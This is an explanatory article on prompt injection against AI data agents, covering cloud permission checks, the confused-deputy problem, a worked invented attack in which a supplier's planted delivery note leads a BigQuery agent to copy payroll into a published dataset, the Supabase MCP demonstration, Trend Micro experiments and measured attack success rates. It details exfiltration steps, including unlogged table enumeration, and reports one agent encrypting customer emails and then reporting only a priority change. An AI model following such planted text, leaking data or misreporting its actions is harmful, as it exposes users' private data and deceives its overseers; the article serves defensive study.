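# Prompt injection and the misuse of an AI data agent's cloud permissions

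## Data agents, cloud permissions and prompt injection

A data agent is software that uses a large language model to plan and run database queries that answer questions about an organisation's data. An employee types a question in ordinary language, and the model writes a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Other software runs the query, and the model turns the result into an answer. The databases are usually hosted in a commercial cloud, where each query runs under an account and the provider's access rules determine which tables that account may read.

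In a prompt injection, an attacker uses text to make a language model follow their instructions. To target a data agent, the attacker can put the text in something the agent will read as it works, such as a customer comment, a support ticket or a web page. If the model follows the instructions, the agent may query tables that no earlier task required and copy their contents to a place the attacker can reach. The theft doesn't break any access rules because the agent's account has permission for each of those steps.

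Google, Databricks and Snowflake all sell data agents. *Google opens BigQuery conversational analytics to users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that Google had made the conversational agent for BigQuery, its cloud data warehouse, generally available. The Databricks product is Genie Agents, formerly Genie Spaces, and the Snowflake product is Cortex Agents. Open-source data agents include DB-GPT and LAMBDA. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both for vulnerabilities, along with the Databricks and Google products.

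### One question, from request to answer

Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks which product category had the most returns last month and what reasons customers gave. The model has no built-in knowledge of the shop's tables, so the agent's software first collects a description of them. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* lists what Genie collects: table and column names with their descriptions, the keys that link tables, sample values from selected columns, example queries, notes from whoever set up the agent, and the earlier chat. The software adds all this and the analyst's question to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output.

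From that context the model generates a query, perhaps this one:

```sql
SELECT category, customer_comment
FROM shop.returns
WHERE returned_on >= '2026-11-01' AND returned_on < '2026-12-01';
```

At this point the query is only text, and the model has no connection to the database. It outputs a request for a tool call, which is one action that the surrounding software carries out. The software sends the query to the cloud service under a particular account, and the service checks whether that account may read `shop.returns`. If it may, the service runs the query and returns the rows. The software adds them to the context, including the customers' comments word for word, and the model generates either an answer or another tool call.

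Snowflake's *Cortex Agents* describes the same cycle as three steps (plan, use tools, reflect and respond) that the agent repeats as often as a request needs. Genie's Agent mode also runs several queries and revises its plan after each result. Revising the plan is useful for a question like "why did returns rise?", where the second query depends on the answer to the first. It also means that a sentence a customer typed into a comment box can influence what the agent does next.

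Injected instructions can reach a data agent from sources other than table cells. In Agent mode, Genie can read files in the company's storage and reach Google Drive and Slack through connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to language models. Snowflake's agents can search the public web, run Python, call procedures that the customer's programmers wrote, and use outside services such as Jira and Salesforce. BigQuery's agent can use PDFs to answer questions.

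Vendors limit what these agents can do. Genie's generated queries are always read-only. According to Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview*, BigQuery's agent cannot change data or call remote functions, and it can reach only explicitly selected sources, up to 100 per agent. Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* describes a similar rule, with a limit of 50 tables or views. These limits protect data from being changed and keep some of it out of the agent's reach. They help less against theft from the tables the agent can still read, since a thief needs only to read the data and find a way to get it out.

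### What a permission check examines

Cloud providers check requests with a system called identity and access management, or IAM. AWS's *How IAM works* lists what Amazon's version receives with each request: the principal (the person or program making the request), the action, and the resource on which to perform it. The request also includes data about the environment, such as the network address and the time, and about the resource, such as its tags. IAM compares all of this with the policies. It refuses requests by default, allows one only if the policies allow every part of it, and lets any explicit denial override any permission.

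Google Cloud describes its permission system as control over "who can do what on which resources". Administrators grant roles, which are bundles of permissions, rather than individual permissions. A role granted on a container such as a project applies to everything inside it. One grant can therefore give an agent access to every table in a project, including tables that someone adds later without considering the agent.

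Neither provider's check has a field for the reason behind a request. If an agent sends two identical queries to a payroll table, one to answer the finance director's question and the other to follow a line hidden in a supplier's invoice, the check gives the same result because the account, operation and table are the same. Administrators can add conditions, such as the time of day, but these are also facts about the request and its target. Google's Privileged Access Manager comes closest to accounting for purpose, because it can require a written justification before granting temporary access. But the justification applies to the grant as a whole, so the service can't use it to determine which later queries serve the stated purpose.

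*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft apply to agents and identifies several gaps. The agent's credential does not encode which task justifies a call. The service receiving the call gets the agent's identity but not the limits of what a person delegated to it. The permission check also does not take into account what the agent has read earlier in the session, so it can allow an agent to read a confidential file and then send an email, two actions that are dangerous only in combination.

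The software between the model and the cloud often leaves the same gap. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three widely known agent-building kits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them restrict which tools a model can call. Before running a call, they check by default that its values have the right form, but not whether a policy allows them. For a data agent, the value that matters is the query, so permission to use the "run query" tool does not limit which queries the agent can run.

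### Whose account the query runs under

The account under which an agent's requests reach the cloud service is its agent identity, and companies arrange it in different ways.

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to software and carries every user's requests. Wang and colleagues point out that this account can usually read far more than most of the agent's users can, and that the database cannot identify which user made a request. In their example, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows, and the agent opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user's own account could not have opened.

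An agent can also have its own identity. Snowflake's *Agent identity* recommends the `SERVICE_AGENT` user type for agents that act under their own authority. Audit records then show which queries came from an agent. However, a separate account does not make the agent's behaviour predictable. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it runs, partly based on what earlier calls returned. An administrator can work out which tables an ordinary program will access by reading its code, but an agent's code alone is not enough to determine this.

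The third arrangement runs each query with the permissions of the person who asked. Genie uses the agent author's credentials only for computing power and checks data access against the end user's identity, so users cannot read tables through the agent that they couldn't read themselves. BigQuery's agent also reaches only what its user may access. Snowflake supports delegated agents of this kind and marks their sessions, so an administrator can hide a sensitive column whenever an agent is active, even from a user who could see it without the agent.

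Running the agent with the asker's permissions stops an employee from using it to read a colleague's salary. It gives much less protection when the asker is honest and has wide access. If a finance director's account can read payroll, so can an agent running under that account, no matter who wrote the instruction that triggered the agent.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the instruction in text that the model will process while working for someone else. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides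 a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

Data agents can encounter injected instructions inside the database. Wang and colleagues imagine a column called `adjustment_note` that outside parties can write to. One cell contains an instruction to export the full customer contact list. When an analyst asks the agent to reconcile the quarter's figures, the agent reads the notes to do so, and the contact list appears in the output. An ordinary question from an innocent user is enough to trigger most of the attacks they studied, so the attacker needs no accomplice inside the company.

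In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces prompt injection to the instruction-following that people want from language models. A model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes), and it cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

Many engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change what the query does. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sets the query's structure in advance and leaves a slot for the surname. The database engine treats anything in the slot as data, not instructions, whatever characters it contains.

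David C argues that a language model has no built-in line between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and at that level it does not distinguish the two. Developers can train a model to prioritise some parts of the text, mark other parts as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They can lower the rate of successful attacks, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

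Recent laboratory work supports the diagnosis. Developers label each part of a model's context, for example as the user's message or a tool's output, and intend the model to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how these labels affect the model's internal activity. The researchers placed identical passages of web text under different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When the researchers applied the classifiers to conversations, the results followed the style of the writing, and they stayed the same when the researchers removed the labels or replaced them with false ones. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user mostly as the user's,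 even when it was labelled as tool output.

The same measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These figures apply to particular models and attacks and are little guide to how often a given company's agent would fail, but they make it hard to regard the labels as a security boundary.

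### The compiler and the billing file

Long before language models, people in computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also altered the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow that, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

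A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy cannot find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the licence. Checking for the name (SYSX)BILL would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Refusing every file in SYSX would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there. In Hardy's account, the underlying problem was that the compiler had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from its licence, and had no way to state which it was using when it opened a file.

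Tymshare's first repair was a command for "switching hats" that let the compiler request a file using only the customer's authority. A request for (SYSX)BILL would then fail. But other programs soon needed to switch between more than two sets of permissions, and other resources besides files needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give, and a name alone would not open any file.

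### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

For an administrator, the most important similarity between a data agent and the compiler is that someone without authority over a resource can name it to a program that has that authority. The program makes the request, and the system guarding the resource checks only the program's permissions. Hardy's point about timing also applies. An agent that can read only the returns table is no danger to payroll, but it becomes a danger when an administrator grants it a role over the whole project, even though its code hasn't changed.

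At Tymshare, however, the attacker was the customer who ran the compiler, so using only the customer's own authority would have stopped the damage. In an indirect injection, the person using the agent is an innocent third party whose authority may well cover the stolen table. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a resource its user is not allowed to access, as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary. That definition fits the shared service account but not the finance director, whose permissions match the agent's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) gives a looser definition that suits this subject better, in which injected content leads an agent to use authority it has for a purpose that nobody who granted it intended.

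Hardy's remedy also depends on a separation between inputs and between operations that a data agent lacks. The compiler received the name of the debugging file as a separate input, and different parts of its code wrote statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. In a data agent, one model composes every query from one mixed body of text, and the finished query doesn't record which sentence supplied the table's name. A company could issue the agent a separate capability for each table, but if the agent held all of them at once, the model's output would determine which one it used, and the attacker's text can influence that output. Surapani and colleagues view capabilities favorably but found no agent framework that enforces them from end to end, and they describe the fit between capabilities and tasks stated in ordinary language as unexplored.

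*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a capability system for agents and proves that it limits several kinds of misuse, including sending data to outside destinations that the task never authorised. It also proves that no monitor of this type that ignores the content and quantity of the data passing through can prevent a leak to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can see.

The main lesson of the NCSC's article is that a programmer can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy". Because attacks will sometimes work, the sensible course is to reduce their likelihood and impact. The article recommends judging impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

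Quarkslab, a security company, concludes that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem and has little to do with models or prompts. Its researchers built a mock medical assistant that looked up patients' records by number. A comment planted in a web page made the assistant fetch a second patient's history, even after the researchers had told the model to discuss only the logged-in patient. The attack failed once they changed the lookup tool to compare the requested number with the login.

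The conclusion is right for that assistant because one rule, that patients can see only their own records, covers every legitimate request. Data agents rarely have such a simple rule. Companies buy them to answer unforeseen questions across tables the user is allowed to read, so a check on the user's identity would let the hijacked query through. Where a rule like Quarkslab's exists, the tool should enforce it. Elsewhere, it is safer to design around the NCSC's assumption.

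Some attacks related to prompt injection call for different defences. Prompt injection makes a data agent misuse permissions its account already has, and the credential never leaves the agent's software. In credential theft, the attacker steals a password or access token and uses it from another machine, and in privilege escalation the attacker gains permissions the account did not have. SQL injection alters the structure of a query that a programmer wrote, but a data agent's model can write a complete and valid query itself. Prompt injection also differs from deliberate abuse by an employee, because the employee using the agent asks an honest question. If the agent runs under that employee's identity, however, the query history may record the theft under the employee's name.

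## One attack followed from planted text to copied data

In this invented example, a retailer has built a data agent that summarises suppliers' delivery notes. The notes are in a BigQuery warehouse of 1,200 tables, and the agent queries them through a service account that can read every table. The account can also write to one dataset (BigQuery's term for a group of tables), where the agent saves its summaries. A nightly job publishes that dataset on a portal where suppliers check how the retailer recorded their deliveries.

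An administrator gave the account read access to the whole project because nobody knew which tables a summary might need.

A supplier sends a retailer a note listing forty cartons of kettles. Below the list, the supplier has added a request, written as if it came from the retailer's data team, to send out staff pay records with the summary. The supplier has no account on the warehouse and doesn't know any table names. Wang and colleagues count data suppliers among the outsiders who can attack a data agent. They assume that such attackers cannot change the model, the agent's code, its policies or the database software, and this supplier's attack doesn't require changing any of them.

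The next morning a warehouse manager asks the agent to summarise the latest deliveries. A model might well ignore the extra paragraph, but in this example the agent follows it.

### Step 1: the agent reads the note

The agent queries the table of delivery notes. According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery audit logs overview*, running a query requires `bigquery.jobs.create`, and reading a table's contents requires `bigquery.tables.getData`. The account has both permissions because the agent's job is to read these notes.

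The log entry for the query looks the same as on any other morning. According to Google Cloud's *BigQueryAuditMetadata*, the record of a query includes the SQL text, the tables it read and the number of rows it produced. The record has no field for the rows themselves, so the planted paragraph never enters the BigQuery log. An investigator could find it only in the notes table, or in a separate log of the agent's tool calls if the developers had set one up.

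Removing a permission here would also have ended the summaries. Instead, the retailer could have passed each note to a model with no tools and let it return only fixed fields, such as a supplier number, a carton count and a damage code. The part of the agent that writes queries would then never have received the paragraph about pay records.

### Step 2: the agent looks up what tables exist

To find the pay records, the agent can query `INFORMATION_SCHEMA.TABLES`, a built-in view with one row for each table in a dataset. Google Cloud's *TABLES view* lists four permissions for this, and the ordinary Data Viewer role includes all of them. An administrator who grants that role so that an agent can read tables also lets it list them. Sensitive tables appear in the list too, because BigQuery checks these permissions on the container, not on each row of the view, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction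 to INFORMATION_SCHEMA*.

A query on the view leaves a log entry like any other query. However, software can get the same information through two BigQuery API methods, ListTables and GetTable, which Google Cloud lists among the methods that produce no audit log. An agent that uses them can survey the warehouse without appearing in the audit log.

If the administrator had granted the role only on the delivery dataset, the agent could have listed only delivery tables. Hiding the names without restricting access would have been a weaker defence, since an attacker can guess that a payroll table has "payroll" in its name.

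### Step 3: the agent queries payroll

The agent finds a table called `hr.payroll` and reads it for the first time. BigQuery checks for `bigquery.jobs.create` and `bigquery.tables.getData` again. The check passes because the administrator granted the role on the whole project, which includes payroll.

This time the log does show something unusual, because an account that had previously read only delivery data has now read `hr.payroll`. But BigQuery records this as an ordinary successful query, and nobody will look at it unless the retailer has set up an alert for tables the agent hasn't read before.

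This step is the simplest to prevent. If the agent had been granted access only to the delivery dataset, BigQuery would have rejected the query, and the agent could still have done its real work. That restriction would protect payroll but not the delivery notes, which the agent has to read to do its job. A supplier could instead ask for a competitor's notes, including quantities and prices. To protect the notes, the retailer would have to limit the agent to one supplier's rows at a time or control what it writes.

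### Step 4: the agent writes the result to the shared dataset

The agent saves the pay records in a new table beside its summaries. Creating the table requires `bigquery.tables.create`, and filling it requires `bigquery.tables.updateData`. The account has both permissions on this dataset because it saves summaries there every day. BigQuery checks whether the account can write to the dataset, but not whether the pay records belong there. *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, from the security company Trend Micro, makes the more general point that role-based permissions do not restrict the content of a permitted write.

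Security staff call this staging, which means gathering copied data in an intermediate place before moving it out. The pay records are still inside the retailer's project, and no outsider can see them yet.

The log's clarity depends on how the agent copied the data. If a single query read payroll and saved the result in the shared dataset, one log entry shows both the source and the destination. If the agent first read the salaries into its context and then wrote them out in a second query, the second entry shows only the destination. The salaries would also appear in that query's SQL text, which BigQuery logs up to a size limit, so the retailer would have another copy of its payroll to protect in the log.

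TrendAI recommends placing a proxy program between the agent and the database to allow only listed combinations of operation, table and column. This agent's list could allow only reading the delivery notes table and adding a row to the summaries table. The proxy would then have blocked the payroll query and the new table. If the summaries table had a free-text column, though, the agent could have put salaries there, so the retailer would also need to limit the columns to numbers and codes or check the text before publishing it.

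### Step 5: the nightly job publishes the data

At 2 a.m. the scheduled job copies the shared dataset to the portal. BigQuery checks the permissions of the job's account, not the agent's, and the job's account is allowed to read the dataset because the job exists to publish it. The log shows the job reading its usual tables and one new table. If the job exports them as files, the log entry also includes the files' addresses. An investigator would have to find the agent's queries from the previous morning to connect the copying with payroll.

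The supplier then logs in to the portal with an account that the retailer issued for reading anything stored there, and downloads the pay records.

The retailer could have prevented this by having the job publish only a fixed list of tables and columns. A perimeter, a cloud rule that blocks data from leaving a defined set of projects, would probably not have helped, because the retailer would have had to allow this transfer for the portal to work. The timing was somewhat lucky, because the pay records sat in the dataset from the morning until 2 a.m., long enough for someone to respond to an alert.

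### The three conditions for a theft

The theft works only if the attacker's text reaches the agent, the agent can read something valuable, and the agent can send it somewhere the attacker can read. These conditions match the three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison defines external communication broadly enough to include tools that load an image or show the user a link, because the address can contain the data.

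The retailer's data left through a publishing job that belongs to a different system. The agent itself can't browse the web or send email, so someone reviewing its list of tools could easily conclude that it can't communicate externally. Anyone reviewing a data agent should therefore find out who can read each place it writes to, and where other software copies the data afterwards. Later sections cover other ways data can leave.

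Removing any one condition stops the theft. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argued in June 2026 that the route by which data leaves is by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. The retailer's case supports this. Suppliers write the notes, so the retailer can't keep untrusted text away from the agent altogether. It can remove the agent's access to payroll but not to the other suppliers' notes. It would lose very little by limiting what the nightly job may publish to a fixed list.

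Even with all three conditions in place, an attack fails if the model doesn't follow the planted text. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. The models ran in the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent. In this mode, software decides whether to block an action instead of asking the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could stop an attack that used a malicious software package. The test used 72 scenarios for coding agents, so it isn't direct evidence about an agent that reads delivery notes. The retailer can check its permissions and its publishing job now, without knowing what suppliers will write in future.

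### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, demonstrated a similar attack in which one tool met all three conditions. Supabase provides databases to people who build apps, and its MCP server lets AI assistants query them. Willison describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. An attacker has filed one of them, with instructions for the assistant to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant does so, and the attacker only has to open the ticket to see the tokens.

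Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the database access each party had. Pomerium has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a gateway for MCP servers. The attacker used the public support form, whose account could only create tickets and messages. The support staff's account could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. The assistant connected with a key called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows an account may see.

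The same ticket would therefore have been harmless if the assistant had used the support staff's account. The attack worked because the developer's assistant had far more access than reading a support ticket requires.

The attack was also shorter than the one on the retailer. The planted text named the table, so the assistant didn't have to search for it. The attacker used the same ticket to plant the instructions and receive the data, with no overnight wait in which someone could have noticed. According to Willison, most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several MCP servers, one that reads private data and another that can send it out. Supabase's server could do all of this alone, as GitHub's could before it.

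This was a demonstration on a database set up for the purpose. It was not a known theft.

### What Supabase accepted and what it changed

Supabase replied on 16 September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which accepts the main finding that connecting an AI agent to a live production database without further safeguards risks leaking data. The writer's first reaction had been to dispute the set-up, but many Supabase users build directly on their production databases and have no security team to stop them. The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside the results. It had tested those warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

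Supabase objected to two parts of the story. First, it said that nobody had reported a customer losing data through MCP by that date. General Analysis had indeed shown only that the attack was possible. But a theft of this kind consists entirely of permitted queries, so a victim could easily miss it, and the lack of reports is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in.

The second objection was that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. This is mostly a dispute about wording. The rules were still in force, but they did not protect the tokens because the assistant's key was exempt from them.

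By then the company had added a read-only mode, a mode that limits the server to one project, and settings that turn groups of tools on or off. Its main advice was to connect AI agents to development databases or anonymised data, never to production data. It also planned access tokens with narrower permissions and a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour.

Supabase has since started hosting an MCP server itself, which it had never done as of September 2025. An earlier version of its guide told developers never to connect the server to production data. The current guide allows it when a task requires production evidence, and recommends limiting the connection to one project, turning on read-only mode, enabling few tools and making the narrowest query that will answer the question. Developers can also limit an access token to one project and to the permissions that the enabled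 tools need. Allowing production use with limits is probably more realistic than a ban, given what the company had said about its users, but it makes the settings more important.

Those settings still depend on the developer. If the developer doesn't select a project, the server gives access to all of them. Read-only mode is also optional, although Supabase recommends it as the default. It runs SQL as a database user that cannot write, which would have stopped the assistant from posting the tokens in the ticket. Willison acknowledged this at the time but saw enormous risk even in connecting a read-only server to a database. The assistant could still have read the tokens, and a developer's assistant often has other tools that can send data elsewhere.

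Supabase has also added a confirmation step for SQL that the server classifies as destructive. This may not help much against theft, because the attack in the demonstration destroyed nothing. The assistant read one table and added a message to another. Some assistants can also be set to answer the confirmations automatically, and Supabase describes the confirmations as a guardrail, not a guarantee that a person has approved anything.

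Most assistants have a setting that asks the user to approve each tool call, and the company recommends leaving it on. An Anthropic study reported by Willison gives reason to doubt how much this protects users. Partway through sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one permission request per tester for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with auto mode, and the testers were developers working with a coding agent. Still, a query that copies a table into a support ticket would probably look less alarming than the commands most of them approved.

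### Trend Micro's experiments with stored text

Trend Micro has tested similar attacks on agents it built or set up. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, a test agent that answers questions from a sample database. A customer service worker asks for a customer's purchase record, which contains planted text in a field such as the feedback or delivery instructions. Instead of summarising the record, the model sends staff an email that looks like a notice from the company's IT department and links to a malicious site. Blocking the routes by which stolen data could reach an outsider wouldn't prevent attacks like this one, because the harm comes from the email.

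Park also tested a cache of search results, which the agent searches by similarity of meaning. An attacker submits an entry with a carefully chosen title, and the agent retrieves it whenever someone asks about something similar. One planted entry can therefore affect many users over a long period.

A newer series covers three more attacks. The first resembles the Supabase demonstration: a support ticket leads an agent to post authentication tokens in a public comment thread. This time the agent used a database connector that was supposed to be read-only. Park reports in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. TrendAI traces the failure to how the connector enforced the restriction. It started a read-only transaction before each query but accepted several SQL statements at once, so a query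 could end the transaction and then write to the database. Someone had published the flaw more than a year earlier, and the connector disappeared from Docker Hub soon after Trend Micro reported it in January 2026. Supabase's approach is more reliable because the database checks the user's permissions on each statement. "Read-only" can mean either arrangement, so an administrator needs to check which one a product uses.

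In the second attack, text in a ticket led an agent to encrypt every email address in a customer table. The agent then reported only that it had updated the ticket's priority. TrendAI reproduced this on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, all well behind today's best. Similarly, the retailer's warehouse manager could receive a good summary of the deliveries while the agent copied payroll, so a normal answer is no evidence that the session was safe.

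The third attack used hidden text in a passport image to make an identity-checking agent leak other customers' records. The agent needed the passport table for its work, just as the retailer's agent needs every supplier's notes, so removing its access wasn't an option. TrendAI recommends row-level security that limits each session to the current customer. Park tested the attack on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and it succeeded fully or partly against nearly every vendor. Because the published results feature prompts that worked, they don't show how often a single attempt would succeed, but they do show that an attacker who can keep trying different wordings has a good chance of finding one that works.

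## Measuring how often agents follow planted instructions

Trend Micro published prompts that worked, but to estimate how often an agent follows planted text, researchers also have to count the attempts that fail. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that meet a condition they set. This rate means little without knowing whether the researchers counted any unauthorised effect as a success or only leaks of private data, and how many attempts they allowed the attacker, which can range from one to two hundred.

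### Tests on six data agents

In the study most directly relevant to data agents, Wang and colleagues tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent). They ran the commercial tests in May 2026 with default governance settings.

The researchers defined 14 attack techniques. For each technique, a language model wrote five versions and fitted each to five company databases, using their real table and column names. That made 25 attacks per technique and 350 in all. BigQuery's agent supports only SQL, so the researchers left out three techniques there and ran 275 attacks. They also ran all 350 on DB-GPT with three other language models, which brought the total to 3,075 tests.

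Six of the techniques are designed to hijack the agent, which means making it take an unauthorised action or produce a forbidden output. Four are designed to make it give a wrong answer, and four to waste computing resources. The hijacking group covers more than indirect injection, because in some of its attacks a malicious user types all the instructions directly to the agent instead of planting them.

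The technique closest to the attack on the retailer is query injection. The attacker plants SQL in a table cell or a column comment, and the agent may then include it in a query of its own. Another technique plants false claims about who the user is or what the agent may access. In two more, someone rebuilds protected data by combining the answers to permitted queries, either by asking a series of questions or by giving the agent one broad task and leaving it to plan the steps. Wang and colleagues found these success rates:

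| Attack | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in the data | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| False access rights planted in the data | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| Protected data rebuilt from a series of questions | 0% | 12% | 8–44% |
| Protected data rebuilt from one broad task | 4% | 12% | 20–40% |

Changing DB-GPT's language model while keeping the rest of its software the same did not remove the problem. Planted SQL succeeded in 24% of tests on DeepSeek-V3.2 and on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% on GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attempt to plant false access rights, so a model can reliably refuse one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another. Success rates ranged from 16% to 44% when the attacker rebuilt protected data from a series of questions, and from 4% to 40% when the attacker used one broad task. DeepSeek was the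 most vulnerable model in both cases. All four models are well behind today's best, and with 25 tests each, the gap between 24% and 48% is only six attacks, so some of it could be chance.

### Why these are not rates of theft

Wang and colleagues counted a hijack attack as a success if it had any unauthorised effect. They graded each attack's "blast radius" on a scale that starts at no effect and rises through effects on a single response, the rest of the session, the container in which the agent runs, and finally the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace.

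Of the 150 hijack attacks on DB-GPT, 59.3% had no effect, 10.7% affected one response, 18.7% affected the rest of the session, and 11.3% reached the container but went no further. The scale measures how far an effect spreads through the system, but stealing data may require very little spread. An agent that printed the whole customer list in one answer could rank below one that changed its plan for the session and disclosed nothing.

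The researchers could not apply the scale to the commercial products, which do not expose the necessary execution records. The 24% for BigQuery therefore means that 6 of 25 attacks had some unauthorised effect. It does not show how many would have sent payroll data to an outsider. BigQuery's agent also has fewer ways to send data out than an agent with email or web access.

The 0% result for Databricks is encouraging. The researchers plausibly explain it by noting that in many of the failed attacks, the agent cited the security or product policy it had to follow. They recommend keeping such instructions in the context throughout a session.

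However, when the researchers planted a document containing a false rule or a forged policy, Databricks's agent gave the attacker's preferred answer in 80% of tests, and BigQuery's did so in 84% to 88%. These attacks don't steal data, but an attacker may achieve their goal just by changing the revenue figure in a board report.

DataInterpreter also had low attack success rates for many techniques, but this was because it often failed to connect the task to the database and so was not exposed to the attack. When it did connect, attacks on it reached the host, network or outside files more often than attacks on any other open-source agent. A low success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent could do its ordinary work during the test.

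The rates could also understate what a determined attacker would achieve. Wang and colleagues chose all their attacks in advance and did not adjust the ones that failed. An outsider with access to a public support form could rewrite a failed attack and submit it in another ticket.

### Leaking data the agent has already seen

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent working for a bank customer will disclose the customer's private data to an attacker. The tests use the 11 tools and 16 user tasks in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for agents.

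The planted text was worded as an important message from the user, with instructions to email details such as the account balance and address to a given recipient before doing anything else. An attack succeeded if any of the sensitive data leaked. The attacker wanted data the agent had already seen during its task, so this agent, unlike the retailer's, didn't have to find and open a new table.

Across six models, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time. Llama 4 (17B) was the outlier at 40%. Success rates varied widely with what the attacker asked for. When the request did not mention a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of tests. When the request was only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.

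Attacks worked better when they asked for a password together with something less sensitive. Most models then disclosed the other detail but withheld the password, although GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked passwords in 18.75% of these tests and Llama 4 in 12.5%. When the request included two extra details, most of the models leaked at least some passwords. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training made the models less likely to disclose passwords. Such training would do little to protect most companies, because a data warehouse is full of salaries, addresses and order histories that look much more like the details the models disclosed.

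The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Injections succeeded about 15% of the time, and more often in tasks that looked up account details or managed logins than in those involving payments or transaction summaries. Alizadeh and colleagues link this to earlier findings that an injection works better when it resembles what the user has asked for. If so, agents whose job is to retrieve data are more vulnerable to attackers who want that data.

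Small changes in wording also affected the success rate. On GPT-4o, a message addressed to "the model" and written as if from "the user" worked 12.69% of the time. Using the correct names for both raised the rate to 16.79%, while using a wrong name lowered it to 11.1%. An attacker can often guess which model a company uses, and employees' names are rarely secret.

Two defences stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks but let some through on the full set of 48, so testing on the smaller set alone had missed some of their weaknesses.

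### Results for newer models

The models in the banking study are now old, and the leading developers have since trained their models to resist injection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's internal test, up from 96.23%. Failures therefore fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. Astra scored 99.99% against direct attacks.

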